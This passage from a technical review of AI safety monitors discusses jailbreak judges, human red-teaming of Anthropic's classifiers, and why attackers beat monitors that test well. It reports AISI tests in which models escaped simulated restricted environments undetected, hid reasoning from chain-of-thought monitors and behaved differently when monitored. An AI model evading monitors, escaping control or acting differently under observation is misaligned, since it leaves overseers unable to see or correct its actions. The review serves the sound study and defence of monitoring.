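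A general-purpose model that receives only instructions has no such set of labelled examples. Its pretraining data may contain almost every topic and style it will have to judge, including published jailbreaks. Three other things can play a similar role: the definition of harm it learned in safety training, the examples its developer used to write the prompt, and the outputs used to choose its threshold. Ordinary text may therefore be unfamiliar to a prompted judge if the policy calls for a verdict that the judge's safety training discouraged.

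The examples used during development are the closest equivalent to an in-distribution test. JADES, a prompted judge, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its developers introduced it with JailbreakQR, the 400 responses on which Mu tested the HarmBench classifier. The 330 responses from *JailMeter* come from developers of a rival judge and mostly involve different attacks.

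Mu's published scores imply that JADES caught about 91% of successful attacks on its developers' own test set and 92% on the rival set, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Its F1 score (multiplied by 100) fell from 92.5 to 89.3 only because successful attacks made up about 53% of the first set and 22% of the second. JADES therefore shows no distribution-shift gap here, though the second set has only 73 successful attacks, so a drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

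### Size, computation and newer models

Mu's comparison also separates the effect of the judging method from that of the model, because five of the six judges used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked for a single overall verdict, as in *JailbreakBench*, the model reached F1 scores of 81.2 and 69.6 on the two sets, far below JADES. Breaking up the question, as JADES does, improved the judge without adding parameters but took more computation per response. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a judge made of several cooperating models reached an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for Llama Guard, which ran 47 times faster. Neither result isolates the effect of step-by-step reasoning, because the methods also gave the models different instructions.

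Some evidence suggests that more capable models make better judges. Among the general-purpose models tested by Alloula and colleagues, scores on tests of general and multilingual knowledge had average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 with judging performance on the multilingual and new-slang prompts. The researchers emphasise the exceptions and conclude that capability is a poor guide to how well a model judges. But with only ten models, correlations of this size are compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a very strong one.

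Across three datasets, judges' F1 scores on one dataset had no statistically significant correlation with their scores on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best judge of the new slang and one of the worst on the multilingual prompts. With 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It does rule out a correlation as strong as the linear relationships seen on many image benchmarks.

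Comparisons of individual models give mixed results on whether larger judges are more reliable. In the Gemini tests described earlier, the more capable Pro missed more attacks than Flash. *MultiBreak* (2026) used two recent safety judges, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, to assess the same outputs from two models, and the judges' estimates of how often attacks succeeded differed by about 30%.

In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), recent general-purpose models did well as judges in an unfamiliar domain. They checked whether AI models had recognised physical risks and chosen a suitable action. GPT-5 agreed with two human experts more closely than any other judge did. On a set of responses about sequences of actions, GPT-5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 each wrongly passed 3 of the 51 responses that people had failed (5.9%, 95% Wilson interval 2–16%). This is encouraging, but the judges received specific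 criteria for each response, and applying those is easier than deciding what counts as harm.

Checking a judge again on new models' outputs takes relatively little work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models approach high-stakes risk prediction, researchers labelled 105 responses from five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 45 more as a challenge set. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5, they labelled another sample. On one question, the judge agreed with them on 43 of 45 responses, but agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.65 because nearly all the labels were the same. A new validation sample therefore needs enough examples of the rarer verdict, which for most safety judges means finding more harmful outputs.

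## What happens when attackers adapt and the watched model changes?

A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test set can overstate its accuracy in deployment, because attackers search for its mistakes and each new watched model behaves differently from the last. Limits on attackers' time and attempts reduce the first problem but don't remove it. Constitutional Classifiers++, the defence most thoroughly tested against human attackers, improved mainly through changes in design rather than size, as far as the two effects can be separated. Updating a monitor from a few examples of a new attack takes few resources and can work quickly. Methods that estimate errors without labels can help pick out doubtful verdicts, but they don't reliably measure a monitor's overall accuracy.

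### Why attackers can beat a monitor that tests well

A baseline line predicts average accuracy on a particular set of unfamiliar cases. Attackers look for something the monitor misses and use it repeatedly, rather than drawing their prompts from that set. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of each of nine types of attack and 20% of a tenth, for an average of 87.5%. A larger version that catches 99% of the first nine types raises the average to 91.1%, but anyone who has discovered the tenth type still gets through four times out of five.

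A low miss rate is also less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which improves their chances, but many attempts are variations on one idea and tend to fail together.

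The usual reply is that real attackers have limited time, information and tries. An outsider may see only whether the system blocked an answer, and each blocked attempt gives the operator evidence of an attack. If the operator suspends an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker's chance of getting past the monitor before then is 18% if the monitor misses 1% of attempts and 64% if it misses 5%. Under limits like these, average recall matters a great deal, and a larger monitor is worth having even if its performance on shifted data improves only as much as its in-distribution performance predicts.

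Attacks that evade a monitor can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had evaded their earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Some evidence suggests that attacks are getting harder. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get around every system they tested. These results cover all of a model's safeguards, so they do not show how much monitors contributed.

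The limits also vary between attackers. Attackers can reset a count of blocked attempts by opening new accounts, and automated tools reduce the effort each attempt takes. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, attackers improved relative to defenders when both sides increased their computation at the same rate.

### Four systems under attack

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured robustness by paying people to attack four successive systems. Participants looked for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if more than five of the answers it obtained were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

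| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per million attempts (95% interval) | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
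| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic built the last system for production. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and produced one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in which the system scored exchanges without blocking them. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

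The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. The intervals in the table, which are not from the paper, overlap widely even though they treat attempts as independent. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The programme also changed for the last two systems, when participants received practice questions with marking criteria, which may have made their attacks more efficient.

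The results depend on who is attacking, too. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through, and a larger classifier would not fix those bugs.

### Did the gains come from design or size?

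None of the three upgrades simply replaced a classifier with a larger one. In the first, the high-risk rate roughly halved when a single classifier began classifying each answer together with its prompt. This also meant that a larger model was classifying the answers, because the new system used a prompt classifier for both jobs and the previous answer classifier had been smaller than the one for prompts. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the added context and how much from the larger model.

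The second upgrade put a screening classifier in front of a newer one about three times its size, so only about 10% of traffic needed the larger model. The high-risk rate stayed the same, and the cost fell by a factor of 5.4. Updating the second-stage classifier and the software that ran it would alone have cut the cost by a factor of three.

In the third, a linear probe took over the screening and also contributed to the final score. The rate fell by about two fifths, even though the second-stage classifier was still built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the new design caused the drop, but the guarded model had also changed from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet's own refusals may have stopped some attacks.

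A test on fixed data gives a cleaner comparison. It used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, and every monitor was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one three times larger. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, apparently because the probe's scores were less correlated with theirs.

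Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained this probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and saw no improvement from using more. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, so it may hinder researchers in those fields even though its overall refusal rate is low.

### When the watched model becomes harder to monitor

Replacing the watched model creates a distribution shift even if users and attackers stay the same. Shire and Kim's results showed that a probe then needs retraining, or at least a new threshold. A monitor that reads text can keep running, but a more capable model may give it less to read.

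Some monitors read the watched model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that these monitors did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

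In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write down difficult reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

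AISI also told models to try to escape simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of that model's runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These tests measure what models can do when instructed and don't estimate how often they do it in ordinary use.

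In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

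The trend for control is not entirely consistent. Earlier work by OpenAI on two families of open models found that larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the gains shrank at larger sizes. Control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with more computation per answer. Reinforcement learning is part of that later training, so its effect on control may depend on how developers use it.

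A larger watched model may therefore help some monitors and hinder others. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes usually did better on larger models, perhaps because those models represent their own actions more clearly. A larger LLM judge cannot read reasoning that the watched model never wrote. It may infer more from the actions alone, but AISI's results suggest that this becomes harder too.

Validation data can also become less representative. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, so transcripts from an obvious test may differ from those the monitor is later used on. Transcripts can change with a single model release. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text.

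### Updating a monitor from a few examples

Instead of trying to prepare for every new attack, a developer can update the monitor soon after one appears. Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard to do this with a classifier of only 137 million parameters. It first decides whether a prompt is unfamiliar, using the Mahalanobis distance

*d*(*x*) = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

Here *f* is the list of the classifier's activations for prompt *x*, averaged over its tokens, *μ* is the average of these lists for safe or unsafe training prompts, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula measures differences relative to the usual variation in each direction. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the distances to the two averages. If that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training prompts, the prompt counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update. The update uses LoRA, which leaves the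 original weights unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on ten types of jailbreak. Its detector flagged about 95% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar. They then updated the classifier on one prompt at a time and measured recall on 50 other prompts of the same type. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard, updated the same way, took a median of 4. When they updated a single classifier on all ten types in turn, it caught every held-out prompt of each type just after training on that type. They did not report whether it still caught the earlier types after training on all ten.

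After updating, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on familiar prompts was 0.85, almost unchanged. Updating all its weights instead of using LoRA gave a score of 0.80, the same as LlamaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version. If F1 measures detection of unsafe prompts, a classifier that flagged everything would also score 0.80, because 640 of the 954 familiar prompts were unsafe. Updating all the weights may have taught AdaptiveGuard to flag nearly everything.

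The experiment could easily miss this kind of failure because every unfamiliar prompt was harmful. In real traffic, many unfamiliar prompts are harmless, such as questions in a new language. The published precision implies that AdaptiveGuard's detector marked about 3.5% of familiar prompts as unfamiliar. If 10 prompts in 10,000 were attacks, it would flag about 345 harmless prompts and nine or ten attacks. Someone would have to label them, or the updates would mostly teach the classifier to block harmless requests.

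Even with labelling, updating a monitor can take far fewer resources than building a larger one. Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter classifier caught only 7 percentage points more unfamiliar harm than their 1.5-billion-parameter one. The two experiments measure different things, though. A larger monitor may catch an attack the first time it appears, while an update helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

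### Estimating errors without labels

An operator who can't label new traffic may still be able to estimate where a monitor is going wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains or prompts a second model to predict whether each guardrail verdict is correct. The paper tests this on 13 datasets, leaving each one out in turn, and averages the results. The prompted version used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples from the other datasets. The ranges cover three ways of choosing its instructions and examples.

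| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's predictions | Datasets where it beat trusting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82–84% | 10–11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76–79% | 6–8 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 81–83% | 9–10 of 13 |

For a yes-or-no verdict, predicting whether it is wrong means classifying the prompt again. Reversing the verdicts that GPT-5.4 marked as wrong would produce a monitor with exactly the accuracy in the third column. The gains may therefore come mainly from GPT-5.4 judging these prompts better than the guardrails do. In that case, CorrectGuard's best version is partly a way of using a more capable model, which costs more to run.

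Versions that need less compute used smaller fine-tuned models or a small network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt. These give a probability for each verdict, so an operator can accept the most probable ones and send the rest for another check. With the best versions, an operator could accept 37.5–52% of verdicts at a 15% error rate, compared with 33–44% when accepting all of them. But the thresholds for accepting verdicts were set using the labelled test results, so an operator without labels could not set them this way.

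The probabilities were unreliable on new data. Even in the best case, when verdicts were grouped by similar scores, average confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points across the groups. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) checks a guardrail's verdicts using the guardrail's own activations instead of a second language model. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm if the number of doubtful verdicts stays above its usual level.

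To test the alarm, they left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and gradually added each one to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs. At the time it sounded, a median of 11.5% of arriving items came from the new category. It also sounded in 14 of 90 runs where the traffic did not change. A simpler test that only compared the guardrail's scores with earlier ones also detected all 100 changes, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms.

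These alarms suit large changes in traffic better than rare attacks. At the rate Sandoval and Topcu added new items, reaching 11.5% would take about 7,300 items after the change began, including about 420 from the new category. An attacker who needs only one success could succeed long before then.

After an alarm, the operator labels some recent traffic and retrains the probes, aiming to bring recall and the false-alarm rate within 5 percentage points of their earlier levels. Retraining met this target in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. The other 21 would have required fine-tuning the guardrail. Many of the successful repairs changed little, since recall on held-out data rose in only 44 of the 79. When new categories arrived one after another, the five test sequences ended after zero to four repairs, two of them because no alarm sounded.

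*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) proposes a way to estimate a model's overall accuracy on unlabelled new data. For each pair of models, the method measures how often the two give the same answer on familiar data and on the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when models' accuracies on the two sets follow a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of neural networks tend to follow almost the same line. The slope and intercept of the agreement line can therefore convert a model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

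For example, suppose one pair of monitors agrees on 92% of familiar cases and 72.7% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 96% and 82.9%. On a probit scale, both points lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.8. A monitor with 95% accuracy on familiar data should then have about 80% on the new data, and this estimate requires no labels for the new data.

The method depends on monitors making different mistakes. If an attack gets past all of them, they agree perfectly and the estimate is too high. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came close to this on some requests. Monitors that share training data or a base model are especially likely to fail together, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for prompts that cause this.
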